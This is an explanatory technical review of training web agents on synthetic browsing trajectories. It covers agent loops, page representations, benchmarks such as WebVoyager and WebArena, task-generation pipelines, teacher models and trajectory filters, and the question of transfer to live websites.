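# Training web agents on synthetic browsing trajectories, and whether the gains hold on live websites

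## Web agents, trajectories and the meaning of transfer

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites for a user. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find a flight or fill in a form, and a language model operates a browser one action at a time until it marks the task as done. Many recent web agents use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, so they can work from screenshots of the page. Developers often train the smaller models on synthetic trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a stronger model doing web tasks.

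It is hard to establish whether this training helps on live websites, meaning real sites on the public internet. A model may improve only on the sites it practised on, or improve on a benchmark without improving in daily use. The answer depends a good deal on what a trajectory contains, where it comes from, and how much the test differs from the training.

### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, captures the current page and passes it to the model with the instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a thought, usually a sentence or two about what is on the page and what to do next, followed by a single action. The harness performs the action in the browser and captures the page again. This repeats until the model ends the attempt or reaches a step limit.

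*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind with seven actions: click, type into a box, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, and answer, which ends the attempt. Each attempt was limited to 15 steps, and retrying an action that had failed with an error counted as a step. Later agents have more actions. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of small web agents from Microsoft, lists 17, including one that stores a fact from the current page for later and one that stops to ask the user a question.

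Suppose the instruction is to find out how late a town library's Eastgate branch stays open on Saturdays, and the browser starts on the library's home page. A trajectory might run like this (the library is made up):

| Step | Observation | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page with a menu bar | Opening hours are probably on the branch pages. | Click at (612, 48), on "Branches" |
| 2 | List of branches, Abbey to Dunmore | Eastgate must be further down. | Scroll down 600 pixels |
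| 3 | More of the list, with a link to Eastgate | This is the branch in question. | Click at (240, 515) |
| 4 | Eastgate page, a cookie notice over its lower half | The notice is covering the hours. | Click at (890, 640), on "Reject all" |
| 5 | Table of hours, Saturday 10 to 4 | That answers the question. | Finish, with the answer "4 pm" |

Real trajectories are often longer. Awadallah and colleagues give an example in which their 9-billion-parameter model tries to reserve a room at the Legoland Hotel in Carlsbad, California, through the travel site Orbitz. The model takes 16 steps. In four of them it clicks the same spot to move the calendar forward to October, and in the last it reports that the hotel is sold out for those nights. Each step is easy, but an agent that stops a month short on the calendar fails the whole task.

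### Three ways to show a page to a model

A browser receives a page as HTML, the code that describes it, and HTML is bulky. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, describe a page with 423 elements that takes up 186,490 tokens (the units in which a model reads its input) as HTML but 1,445 as a screenshot. Developers mostly use one of three forms that are more compact than HTML.

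The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page that browsers keep for assistive software such as screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes each entry as an element's role (such as a link), its text and its properties, preceded by an identifying number. The model picks its target from this list by number. For example, a button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart", and the model writes "click [1582]" to press it.

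A plain screenshot has no such numbers, so the model has to supply the pixel coordinates of each click, a skill known as grounding. Even if its thought names the right button, the action fails if the click misses. The Fara-1.5 models work this way, receiving only the page's web address in addition to the screenshot. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *MolmoWeb*, an open project led by the Allen Institute for AI. They argue that an accessibility tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens per page, while representations drawn from the page's code differ between sites, change with small updates and can miss content that the page generates as it runs.

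The third form, a screenshot with numbered marks, is a compromise. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), every interactive element gets a numbered box on the image, and the model answers with the number. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. He and colleagues completed 59.1% of their tasks with marked screenshots and 40.1% with the accessibility tree alone. Zheng and colleagues, using the same family of model, got only 14 to 24% of steps right with marks, against 33 to 42% when the model picked its target from a list of text descriptions. When a person located the element the model had described, the figure rose to between 62 and 65%, so the model was mostly better at planning a step than at selecting the right element. He and colleagues also supplied the text of each marked element, which may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results. They scored whole tasks on live sites,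 while Zheng and colleagues scored single steps on saved pages.

The stronger agent that produces the trajectories (the teacher) and the model that learns from them (the student) can receive the page in different forms. MolmoWeb's main teacher read accessibility trees and identified the elements it acted on by number. Gupta and colleagues saved a screenshot at every step and converted those numbers to coordinates, so the student could learn from the images.

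### The formal definition

Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, a paper from Apple, treat web navigation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing everything. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the conditions the browser can be in
- a set of actions $A$
- a set of observations $O$
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the chance of each next state after an action
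- a reward $R$, which marks success

In the library example, the state at step 4 includes the table of hours, but the observation does not because the cookie notice blocks it.

Write $I$ for the instruction and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is the model with its trained weights $\theta$. He and colleagues count the thought as part of the action, and on that convention the model chooses

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid I, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

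A trajectory of $n$ steps is the instruction followed by the observation-action pairs in order:

$$h = \big(I, (o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \dots, (o_n, a_n)\big).$$

A trajectory does not include the hidden states, so anyone who later reads it, whether to train a model or to decide if the attempt succeeded, has only what was on the screen.

In practice, the model usually gets less than the full history. He and colleagues kept every thought and action but only the three latest observations. Awadallah and colleagues also chose three screenshots, as the best trade-off between performance and input length. The model therefore no longer has access to a price it saw six pages earlier unless it wrote the price down.

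The transition function also differs between self-hosted and live sites. In WebArena, whose sites run on the researchers' own machines, Zhou and colleagues made it deterministic and provided scripts to restore the starting state. On a live site, the same click can bring up an advertisement, a new layout or a block on automated visitors. Rewards differ too. WebArena's programs can check a site's database for an order, but outside researchers don't have that access to Amazon's database. For live sites, researchers generally use a model as a judge to assess from the trajectory whether the agent did the task.

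### Why demonstrations are scarce

Developers can train language models on text that people have already put on the web, without paying anyone to write it. But people do not publish logs of where they clicked and why, so somebody has to record browsing on purpose.

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected the trajectories in *Mind2Web* from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They chose 137 websites, mostly by popularity in the United States. The workers proposed tasks and then carried them out in a browser with a recording tool, confirming the element and then the operation at each step. The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings themselves. They discarded 61, reworded the task in 390 and cut unnecessary steps from 187. That left 2,350 tasks, with an average of 7.3 actions each. Setting aside the test sets left a very small training set of 1,009 tasks on 73 sites.

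Recordings also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) rechecked 650 randomly selected Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference trajectories.

Seventy-three sites are few compared with the variety of the web. Deng and colleagues' best model got 52.0% of steps right on sites it had trained on and 38.9% on unfamiliar ones, and they attribute the gap mainly to differences in site design and interaction. If they are right, recordings from many more sites should help more than additional recordings from the same ones, but recording by hand is a slow way to cover many sites.

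By 2023 and 2024, large proprietary models could do some web tasks with no special training. This allowed another approach, in which researchers have such a model browse, keep the attempts that seem to have worked, and train a smaller model on them. *Fara-7B* (2025), the report on Microsoft's previous web agent, shows how large such a dataset can be, with 145,000 trajectories over 70,000 web domains at roughly a dollar each. That is about two trajectories per domain, whereas Mind2Web has many tasks on each of a few sites. The report also explains why one would train a smaller model, since a dollar per task is acceptable for making data but probably too expensive for serving users.

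Researchers still record people browsing. Gupta and colleagues collected 36,000 human trajectories for MolmoWeb, fifteen times as many as Mind2Web has, but their synthetic trajectories outnumber the human ones by more than three to one.

### Synthetic trajectories and synthetic websites

In a synthetic trajectory, a program or model takes the actions. A synthetic website is an artificial site built for training or testing, which runs locally and which a researcher can reset. Either can occur without the other. The MolmoWeb teacher produced synthetic trajectories on live websites. In WebArena, people provided a human baseline on synthetic websites, completing 78% of the tasks. Awadallah and colleagues used both for part of their data, running a teacher on six synthetic sites that stand in for email, calendars and other services that normally require a login.

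A synthetic trajectory recorded on a live site contains real pages, including their clutter, and only the behaviour is artificial. On a synthetic site the pages are artificial too, so the student may not have trained on pages with advertisements or slow-loading menus before its first live test. But on a synthetic site the agent can send the email or confirm the purchase without harming anyone.

Some cases fall between live and synthetic sites. Kar and colleagues recorded the network traffic of real sites and replayed it offline, so the pages are real but fixed at the time of recording. They also had a coding agent write thousands of synthetic sites. A replica is a synthetic site modelled on a particular real site, and what a model learns on it may transfer more easily to the original than to sites in general. Tasks can be synthetic too. A model wrote most of the instructions in the WebVoyager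 benchmark, which uses only live sites.

### The benchmarks

WebVoyager, which He and colleagues published along with their agent, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. They started from tasks adapted from Mind2Web, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more, and checked the results by hand. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed answer, so people or a judge model score the agent's work.

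Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue and colleagues built it because they considered WebVoyager too easy and too narrow. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks unchanged, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier live version and wrote 75 new ones. They call a task easy if a person needs at most five steps (83 tasks), medium if six to ten (143) and hard if eleven or more (74).

Multimodal-Mind2Web tests models on recorded pages, not live websites. Zheng and colleagues cleaned the Mind2Web recordings and matched each saved page with its screenshot. The model sees one page at a time, along with the correct actions up to that point, and predicts the next action. The usual measure is step success rate, the share of steps on which both the element and the operation match the recording, so a different route that would also have worked counts as a mistake.

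WebArena has 812 tasks on synthetic websites: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system for an online store, plus a map and an encyclopedia. Zhou and colleagues built the sites from open-source software and filled them with data from real websites. Programs check the outcome, so an agent can complete a task by any route that produces the right result.

### Four distances of transfer

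Transfer means improvement on tasks or websites other than those in the training data. The word covers achievements of very different size, and it helps to sort them by how far the test lies from the training:

1. New tasks on trained sites. The model has practised on the test site, with other instructions.
2. New live sites. The model has trained on some live sites and faces others that were absent from its training data.
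3. From synthetic to live sites. The model has practised on artificial sites and faces real ones.
4. From benchmark tasks to ordinary use. The model does well on a benchmark, and the question is what happens when people give it their own errands.

The first two go back to Deng and colleagues, who split their test data into new tasks on familiar sites, new sites in familiar domains such as travel or shopping, and new domains. Their best model found new domains no harder than new sites, getting 39.6% of steps right on new domains and 38.9% on new sites. That is a reason to count new sites and new domains as a single distance, though the evidence comes from saved pages and models that are now old.

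Without the list of training sites, one cannot tell which distance a benchmark score measures. WebVoyager's 15 sites are famous, and a developer who collects trajectories from popular websites will probably include some of them. Gupta and colleagues state that the tasks for their synthetic trajectories covered popular websites and benchmark evaluation sites, so some of MolmoWeb's success on live benchmarks may reflect transfer across the first distance rather than the second.

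Live test sites can also differ in how closely they resemble the synthetic training sites. Awadallah and colleagues built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, HuggingFace and GitHub, trained a model on them and tested it on the four originals. Kar and colleagues trained on a mix of cached pages and invented sites, then tested on live sites; none of the invented sites was a copy of a particular test site. A gain in the first experiment shows that a good replica can stand in for its original, but it is weaker evidence that training on artificial sites improves a model's performance on the web in general.

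Ordinary use is the hardest of the four to test, partly because of what benchmark builders leave out. He and colleagues excluded sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that screens out automated visitors. Xue and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous instructions and tasks on sites with strong bot protection. These choices are sensible for a fair test, but a library user may well want the agent to renew whatever is due this week, which requires a login, involves a vague instruction and changes the library's records.

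## Choosing websites and writing tasks

Training data tends to have the same gaps as the benchmarks, and many of them arise when developers choose websites and tasks, before the teacher starts browsing. Developers mostly have a model propose tasks for a site, extract tasks from tutorials, or let an agent explore a site and write the instruction afterwards.

### Proposing a task from a page

The most direct method is to give a model some information about a website, have it write a task that a visitor might want done, and send the teacher to attempt it. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, gave the model very little to go on. Their pipeline, InSTA, works like this:

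1. Take the top million sites in Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, ranked by PageRank (a score based on links from other sites).
2. Give Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the address of each site, along with general instructions and examples but nothing from the site itself.
3. Have the model write one task, or "N/A" if the site seems harmful or otherwise unsuitable.
4. Send an agent to attempt each task in a browser.

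The model rejected 85% of the sites, which left about 150,000. Writing the tasks took 14 hours on 16 GPUs.

Language models guessing from a site's address proposed feasible tasks more often than human annotators did. Trabucco and colleagues had people attempt tasks on 100 sites and report which ones were possible. They judged 75% of Llama's tasks possible, along with 89% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and 54% of those from human annotators. The annotators did as well as the models on popular sites but much worse on obscure ones, which they didn't know. Llama wrote the tasks for the full run, so if that 75% rate holds there, about 37,000 of the 150,000 tasks were impossible.

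In a test of the site filter on 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable sites, Llama rejected every unsuitable one, but only 77% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected about 15 suitable sites. That is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping agents off harmful sites, but it means the remaining sites are not a representative sample of the web.

Explorer, a pipeline from Pahuja and colleagues (2025), produced 94,000 trajectories from 49,000 URLs. According to *AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes a task from a site's home page and then refines it as the agent visits more pages. For example, a vague task like "look for running shoes" can become a request for a particular pair that the shop sells.

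*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a selection step. Its model receives the page's screenshot, accessibility tree, address and title, and writes three candidate tasks. It then checks all three against the page and keeps the one that looks easiest to carry out. This takes some extra computation, but probably less than a wasted browser session.

A model that has a free hand will often come up with the same few kinds of task. InSTA's largest categories include news search, recipe search and product lookup. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues leave fewer of the choices to the model. An agent first explores each site, and the pipeline stores a summary of what it found. A program then draws values for several properties of the task:

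- the site, from 18 categories, with popular sites more likely to come up
- the complexity, in six levels from 1–5 steps to 50–100 or more
- the phrasing, with six styles that include formal, casual, ambiguous and the clipped fragments people type on a phone
- the interaction with the user, with seven types such as none, a confirmation or a correction
- whether the task is possible at all

Excluding the site, that makes 6 × 6 × 7 × 2 = 504 combinations. The model receives the summary and the drawn values, picks an intent (such as comparison research) and a persona (such as a student on a budget) that suit the site, and writes the instruction. The instructions range from "just need the GCP Docs page for Cloud Billing" to a request to compare three suitcases that Wirecutter recommends, put the best value in the cart and stop before checkout. A rule then removes obvious failures, such as refusals,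 and a judge model removes tasks that don't describe anything real. Ambiguous tasks stay if they sound like something a user would type.

The impossible tasks are deliberate, presumably so that the student also learns to report that something can't be done, as in the Legoland example.

Gupta and colleagues use a similar grid for some of MolmoWeb's tasks. It combines five intents, 13 domains, four levels of difficulty and four of ambiguity, which makes 1,040 cells. GPT-4o writes a set number of tasks for each cell. They define difficulty by the number of constraints in the request, not the number of steps it takes. They also write each request at three levels of detail, from a bare goal ("Find Lavazza coffee for pickup at walgreens") to a version that spells out the search and every filter. Users will often type only the bare goal, so a student trained only on detailed instructions would be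 poorly prepared for such requests.

### Turning tutorials into tasks

A proposed task is a model's guess about what people want. A tutorial is better evidence, since somebody thought the task worth explaining, and it comes with the steps. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentTrek*, make use of both:

1. A classifier picks out texts on the internet that look like tutorials.
2. A language model turns each one into a task with step-by-step instructions.
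3. An agent follows the instructions on the real site, and another model checks whether it succeeded.

Xu and colleagues put the cost at $0.55 per high-quality trajectory, about half of what Fara-7B's cost.

An earlier method, *Synatra* (2024), doesn't use a browser. A model rewrites a how-to article as a series of browser commands and makes up whatever the article leaves out, including which elements to click and what text to type. If the article is about a phone or desktop app, the model is told to assume that a web version exists. This is cheap, but the steps are not guaranteed to work on any real site.

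*TongUI* (2025) extends the idea to video tutorials from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. Speech recognition transcribes the narration, and a language model extracts the task and a rough description of each step. The transcript's timestamps help locate the frames that show the important actions.

The main weakness of tutorials is their limited coverage. *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on agents that consult tutorials, reports that only 113 of WebArena's 301 task templates matched instructions in official tutorials or documentation, and those were for the content management system and the code-hosting site. Blog posts would probably cover some more. But people write tutorials about procedures that confuse their readers, and rarely about looking up facts such as a library's Saturday hours, so lookup tasks are scarce in this kind of data.

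### Acting first and writing the instruction afterwards

Proposals and tutorials both supply the instruction first, but the site may not support it. In retroactive labelling, an agent first acts on a site without an instruction, and a model then reads the record and writes a task that the actions would accomplish. NNetNav (Murty et al., 2024) and OS-Genesis (Sun et al., 2025) both begin this way.

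Faisal and colleagues describe OS-Genesis as a random walk through an interface. A model infers a task from individual interactions, and an agent then attempts that task to produce the final trajectory. This later attempt loses part of the advantage of inferring tasks from interactions, because the agent can fail at a task the model inferred wrongly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists OS-Genesis with only 1,000 examples and GPT-4o as the teacher.

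Gupta and colleagues avoid the second attempt in one part of MolmoWeb's data:

1. Starting from the home pages of 500 popular sites, a model picks a varied set of links on each page, then does the same on the pages they lead to, down to a depth of four.
2. Each path from the home page to the end of a branch becomes a list of addresses to visit.
3. A script with no language model replays the path, scrolling to each link and clicking it. If it can't reach a page, the path ends at the last one it did reach.
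4. A model reads the whole path and writes an instruction that fits it.

This produced 16,000 trajectories at low cost, and checking them only requires comparing addresses. But the trajectories consist only of clicks and scrolls, so a student can't learn how to use a search box or fill in a form from them. They make up 2% of MolmoWeb's training mixture.

Some methods combine the two orders. Tang and colleagues describe one, Learn-by-interact, in which an agent acts based on a site's documentation and a model then rewrites the instructions to match what happened.

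### The same page, two ways

Suppose the home page of the made-up library has a catalogue search box, a link to the branches and a menu called "Services". A model that reads this page and proposes a task might write:

> Find out whether the library has *Middlemarch* as an audiobook.

Finding an audiobook by title in a library catalogue sounds like something a person would ask for. The teacher has to type the title, choose a format and read a list of results, which is good practice for the student. But the model can't know whether the catalogue has an audiobook filter or works without a library card until it tries the task.

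Now suppose an agent wanders through the site with no task. It opens "Services", clicks "Study rooms", then "Eastgate", and stops at a list of three rooms. A model that reads the whole path might write:

> Find out how many people fit in the largest study room at the Eastgate branch.

The answer is certainly there, and the path to it works. The agent also found a function that was not visible on the home page. But the request is a little odd because it depends on where the agent happened to stop. The trajectory also contains no typing.

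The label also depends on how much of the path the model reads. If it reads only the last click, it might write "Book a study room at Eastgate". That request is more natural, but the agent opened the page without booking anything, so a student trained on this pair would learn to stop there.

Faisal and colleagues give a real example of a task that doesn't match its path. On WebArena's forum, their exploring agent searched for a post about a Spider-Man film, edited it, commented on it and replied to a comment. The task written for this path was to view all the comments on the post, which needs only the search. To fix such mismatches, they have an agent carry out the task again with the original path as a hint, and they save the shorter version. This seems to help a lot, but the sample is small. A model trained on the raw explorations completed three of the 26 forum tasks (11.54%), while one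 trained on the repaired trajectories completed nine (34.62%). Part of the gap may come from scrolling, which the exploring agent does not do.

### Many sites or a few in depth

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to spread the tasks over websites. Deng and colleagues' results on unfamiliar sites favour using many sites, and Tang and colleagues go furthest, collecting one trajectory from each of 203,238 sites. They draw URLs from Common Crawl, then remove dead links, file downloads, nearly empty pages and sensitive sites. They also open each site from their own machines, because a site that works for most visitors may block their IP addresses. Their browsers vary in screen size and language so that the student trains on different layouts.

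The pipelines differ enormously in how many tasks they take from each site:

| Pipeline | Websites | Trajectories or tasks | Per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserForge | 203,238 | 203,238 | 1 |
| InSTA | about 150,000 | about 150,000 | 1 |
| Explorer | 49,000 URLs | 94,000 | about 2 |
| MolmoWeb, main teacher only | 1,300 | 70,000 | about 54 |
| AutoSurfer | 4 | up to 4,000 | up to 1,000 |

The figures for BrowserForge and InSTA include failed attempts. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier pipelines added trajectories without adding many new sites. Based on controlled comparisons, they attribute part of their model's improvement on live sites to website coverage.

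Faisal and colleagues make the case for depth. They argue that proposals based on a home page and random walks both miss much of what a site can do, especially functions inside menus and dropdown lists. BrowserForge is open to the same objection, since its model writes tasks from what is visible on a single page. Their own program, AutoSurfer, explores a site systematically:

1. Start a queue of pages with the home page.
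2. Take the next page from the queue and have a model list the simple tasks on it, skipping those already known from earlier pages.
3. Plan to try every element that belongs to the page's template, such as a search box, but only a few of those that vary with the content, such as links to individual forums.
4. Carry out each simple task. If it opens a new page, add that page to the queue, along with the actions that led there. If the page stays the same but changes moderately in appearance, a menu has probably opened, so list the new items and try those as well.
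5. When at least three connected actions add up to something useful, have a model describe them as one task and rate its completeness from 1 to 5. Keep it if the rating is 3 or more.

On the forum site, the link to a user's settings is in a menu that opens only after a click on the profile name. AutoSurfer opens the menu, finds the link and records both clicks as the way to reach the settings. It also writes questions about the information on each page. It stops when the queue is empty or it has 1,000 tasks.

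To test the data, Faisal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on tasks from four WebArena sites and ran it on 194 benchmark tasks from the same four. They did the same with data from three other methods, including SynthAgent, a refinement of OS-Genesis:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 9.36% |
| Explorer | 4.64% |
| OS-Genesis | 13.40% |
| SynthAgent | 19.59% |
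| AutoSurfer | 24.23% |

GPT-4.1, the much larger model that generated AutoSurfer's data, completed 25.77% of tasks. Training a separate model for each site gave almost the same result as training one model for all four (23.71%). AutoSurfer's tasks were slightly more varied, with a diversity score of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.75 for OS-Genesis and SynthAgent.

These results are encouraging but don't settle the argument. AutoSurfer's lead over SynthAgent is nine tasks, which could be luck. Explorer's low score is a poor test of breadth, because the method relies on thousands of sites and found fewer than two tasks per site in this experiment. Some of AutoSurfer's advantage may also come from repairing the trajectories rather than from finding more functions.

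Faisal and colleagues tested their models on the same sites they used for training. This suits their purpose, which is to build models for particular websites, and someone who needs an agent for one company's site has good reason to explore that site thoroughly. However, this setup doesn't test whether practice with the menus of four sites helps on a fifth. For an agent that has to work across the web, training on many sites seems the safer choice.

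### Impossible, trivial and expired tasks

Adding constraints to a task makes it harder, but also more likely to have no solution. Gupta and colleagues had a model write tasks as strict sequences of searches and filters, some of which matched nothing on the site. For some of their tasks, they switched to a looser format in which the agent has to reach a page and sometimes answer a question about it.

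Tasks can also be too easy to teach an agent much. Gupta and colleagues' prompt for step-by-step tasks specifies 3 to 10 steps and 5 to 10 minutes of work. Trabucco and colleagues keep easy tasks at first, then discard any trajectory with fewer than three actions.

Tasks also expire, a problem known from Mind2Web. Gupta and colleagues prompt for booking dates in 2026, and for older dates or relative ones such as "last 30 days" in tasks that search existing records. Expiry does little harm to trajectories that a teacher has already recorded, because the saved pages still match the actions. It matters more when a developer wants a better teacher to redo old tasks or the student to practise on them directly.

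Almost every pipeline also excludes logins and payments. Tang, Gupta, Faisal and their colleagues all do so when they generate tasks for real or benchmark sites. *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI article about a later version of InSTA, describes similar rules. Tasks could be no longer than 20 words and could not involve logging in, changing anything on the site or visiting another one. A typical task was "Find a scenic hiking trail in the Blue Ridge Mountains."

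The rules sensibly prevent thousands of unsupervised agents from opening accounts and placing orders, but they also leave the student with a lot of practice at finding things and very little at acting on what it finds. Awadallah and colleagues point out that an agent trained only on the open web never observes a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message. Their synthetic sites are meant to fill that gap.

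### Benchmark sites in the training data

A developer also has to decide whether to train on sites that appear in the benchmarks. Tang and colleagues use a blacklist to remove them. If the blacklist is complete, their model's score on Online-Mind2Web measures how well it transfers to live sites it wasn't trained on.

Gupta and colleagues do the reverse. For a given website, they show a model all the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web tasks on that site and have it write similar tasks that are not just paraphrases. For Online-Mind2Web, they sometimes substitute a similar site when generating tasks for synthetic trajectories. Their hand-written templates for those trajectories also concentrate on WebVoyager's sites. They say that their other tasks reflect their own biases, which probably differ from the benchmarks', and that they wanted to close this gap.

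The MolmoWeb paper discloses this, and it is a reasonable way to build a model that does well on popular sites. But MolmoWeb's WebVoyager score reflects practice with similar requests as well as the same sites, so it isn't directly comparable to the score of a model that never visited those sites in training.

It is hard to tell how much the borrowing helped. The larger MolmoWeb model beat Fara-7B by 16 points on DeepShop, a shopping benchmark that supplied no example tasks, but by only 5 points on WebVoyager and 1 on Online-Mind2Web. That suggests the borrowed tasks are not the main reason for its lead. But Fara-7B may have been trained on some of the same sites, and the two models differ in many other ways. Measuring the effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the benchmark sites.

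## Recording trajectories and discarding the failures

Once a developer has a website and a task, the teacher attempts the task and the harness records the trajectory. Many attempts fail, and people can't review a hundred thousand recordings, so developers use programs and models to decide which attempts the student should learn from. These checks let through more failures than one might expect, so the teacher's failure rate also matters.

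### Choosing a teacher

MolmoWeb's main teacher is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which works from text alone. It picks elements from the accessibility tree by number, and a program supplies the coordinates, so it never has to find a button in an image. This probably prevents many misplaced clicks. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the tree contains details of page structure that a screenshot doesn't show, so the teacher takes more direct routes.

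The student's task is harder because it must locate the same button in the pixels and read the page's text from the image. Gupta and colleagues give both requirements as likely reasons why their 8-billion-parameter student completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 85.6% for the teacher. The teacher is presumably also much larger.

They built a second teacher as a team of three. A planner sets the next subgoal, such as opening the page for the library's Eastgate branch. An operator, which is the same text-only agent, takes one browser action at a time. A verifier checks the five latest screenshots to see whether the subgoal is complete. The planner sets a new subgoal when the current one is complete or after five steps without success. The team completed 78.5% of WebVoyager tasks, against 74.4% for the single agent with a limit of 30 steps. Raising that limit to 100 helped the single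 agent more than adding the other roles did, bringing it to 85.6%.

Fara-7B's teacher had an orchestrator that directed several workers. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues replaced this team with a single agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 67% to 83%, but the newer model probably accounts for much of the gain, so this doesn't show that single agents are better than teams. The researchers also made the change because the student will work alone, so a single agent's trajectories are closer to what it will have to do, and because it is easier to swap in a better model when there is no team to redesign around it.

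### Shortcuts and side effects

A strong teacher may use methods that the student can't copy. Many sites encode a search in the page's address, so a model that has learned the format can write an address containing the search terms, price limit and sort order, and go straight to the results. Awadallah and colleagues forbid this because such addresses are hard for smaller models to reproduce, and a trajectory that uses one gives the student no practice with the search box or filters. For the same reason, they give the teacher a set of actions that mirrors the student's.

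The teacher also must not take irreversible actions on live sites. When it needs more information, it can ask a second model that plays the user. A third model screens each question first. Questions about filters or preferences go through, but if a question would lead to a real login or checkout, the pipeline stops the attempt and discards it. The simulated user can also add a follow-up request after the task is done, which gives the student practice with longer conversations.

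### Filters for whole trajectories

Filtering by a fixed rule takes the least compute. Tang and colleagues discard any BrowserForge trajectory that doesn't end with the "finish" action or that contains malformed actions. This removes trajectories where the teacher ran out of steps, but not those where it finished with the wrong answer.

Tang and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, as a judge to catch the wrong answers. They give it the task and the last three screenshots, and ask whether the agent did what the task required. Three screenshots are enough to check the library's opening hours, but probably too few for a task that compares prices across six pages, because the early prices are no longer visible. The rule and the judge together keep only about 30% of BrowserForge's 1.8 million steps.

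Other judges receive more information. Gupta and colleagues filter trajectories with the WebVoyager judge, which receives the agent's final answer and normally all the screenshots. The judge in *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also receives the list of actions and a text version of the whole last page, including anything below the visible area.

Awadallah and colleagues use a more elaborate judge for live sites, the Universal Verifier. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same Microsoft researchers, describe it in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It works like this:

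1. A model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. It works from the task alone, because in early versions a model that also had the trajectory tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and selects the most relevant ones for each.
3. A model scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's actions and words and once with the screenshots. A mismatch can expose a claim that the agent made up.
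4. A separate check looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. The verifier gives a process score, for how well the agent acted, and a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. Some criteria depend on what the agent finds, such as what to buy if the first choice is out of stock.

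Suppose the task is to report when the Eastgate branch closes on Saturday and how many people fit in its largest study room. The rubric might give 2 points for reaching the right branch and 4 for each answer. An agent that gets the room's capacity wrong earns 6 points out of 10, or 0.6. Awadallah and colleagues require at least 0.8, so they would reject this trajectory. But if the room list requires a login and the agent reports that, it scores 1.0, even though the user gets only one of the two answers. The student therefore trains on examples of how to handle an obstacle as well as examples of success.

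A Fara-1.5 trajectory must pass two more checks. One judge rates its efficiency from 1 to 5, looking for loops and unnecessary actions, and the trajectory needs at least a 4. Another checks critical points, moments when the agent should consult the user, such as before a final purchase. It rejects any trajectory in which the agent goes ahead without permission. On synthetic sites, the pipeline can replace the rubric with a check of the site's stored data.

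### Filters for single steps

A successful trajectory may still contain a misclick, which a filter for whole trajectories keeps. *WebSTAR* (2025) describes a filter for individual steps. A model grades each step in the successful trajectories, and the student trains only on the good ones, though the bad ones stay in the history it reads. This leaves about half the data, but students trained this way consistently did better than those trained on every step.

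The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated actions. If the teacher clicks a dead button four times and then goes back, the student learns to go back after clicks that had no effect, but not to repeat the click. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on desktop software, does much the same with steps that don't fit the agent's intention. This seems better than cutting the mistakes out entirely, because the student will make its own mistakes and needs to know how to recover.

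### Repairing the task and the trajectory

Sometimes the task is at fault, not the teacher. SynthAgent, which Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision*, repairs tasks while the teacher is working on them. A repair starts when one of these things happens:

- The page lacks something that the task refers to.
- The task lacks a detail that the agent needs, such as a username.
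- The agent is stuck, meaning that three actions in a row had no effect or that it has gone through the same loop twice.

A model then rewrites the task to fit what the agent has found, changing it as little as possible. If the library's catalogue has no audiobooks, a search for *Middlemarch* as an audiobook might become a search for the printed book.

The repair creates a new problem because the teacher took the earlier steps for the old task. After the attempt, a model therefore reviews the whole trajectory against the final task. It can remove steps, swap two that don't depend on each other, discard the trajectory or leave it unchanged. The method saves compute by not replaying the edited trajectory in a browser, but after a swap, a screenshot may no longer match the actions before it. Swaps made up only 4.1% of the edits, so the damage is probably small.

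Wang and colleagues tested the repairs by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from WebArena's sites. Without this training, the model completed 8.80% of the test tasks.

| Repairs | Attempts completed by the teacher | Test tasks completed by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Task and trajectory | 96.5% | 20.80% |
| Task only | 73.8% | 16.81% |
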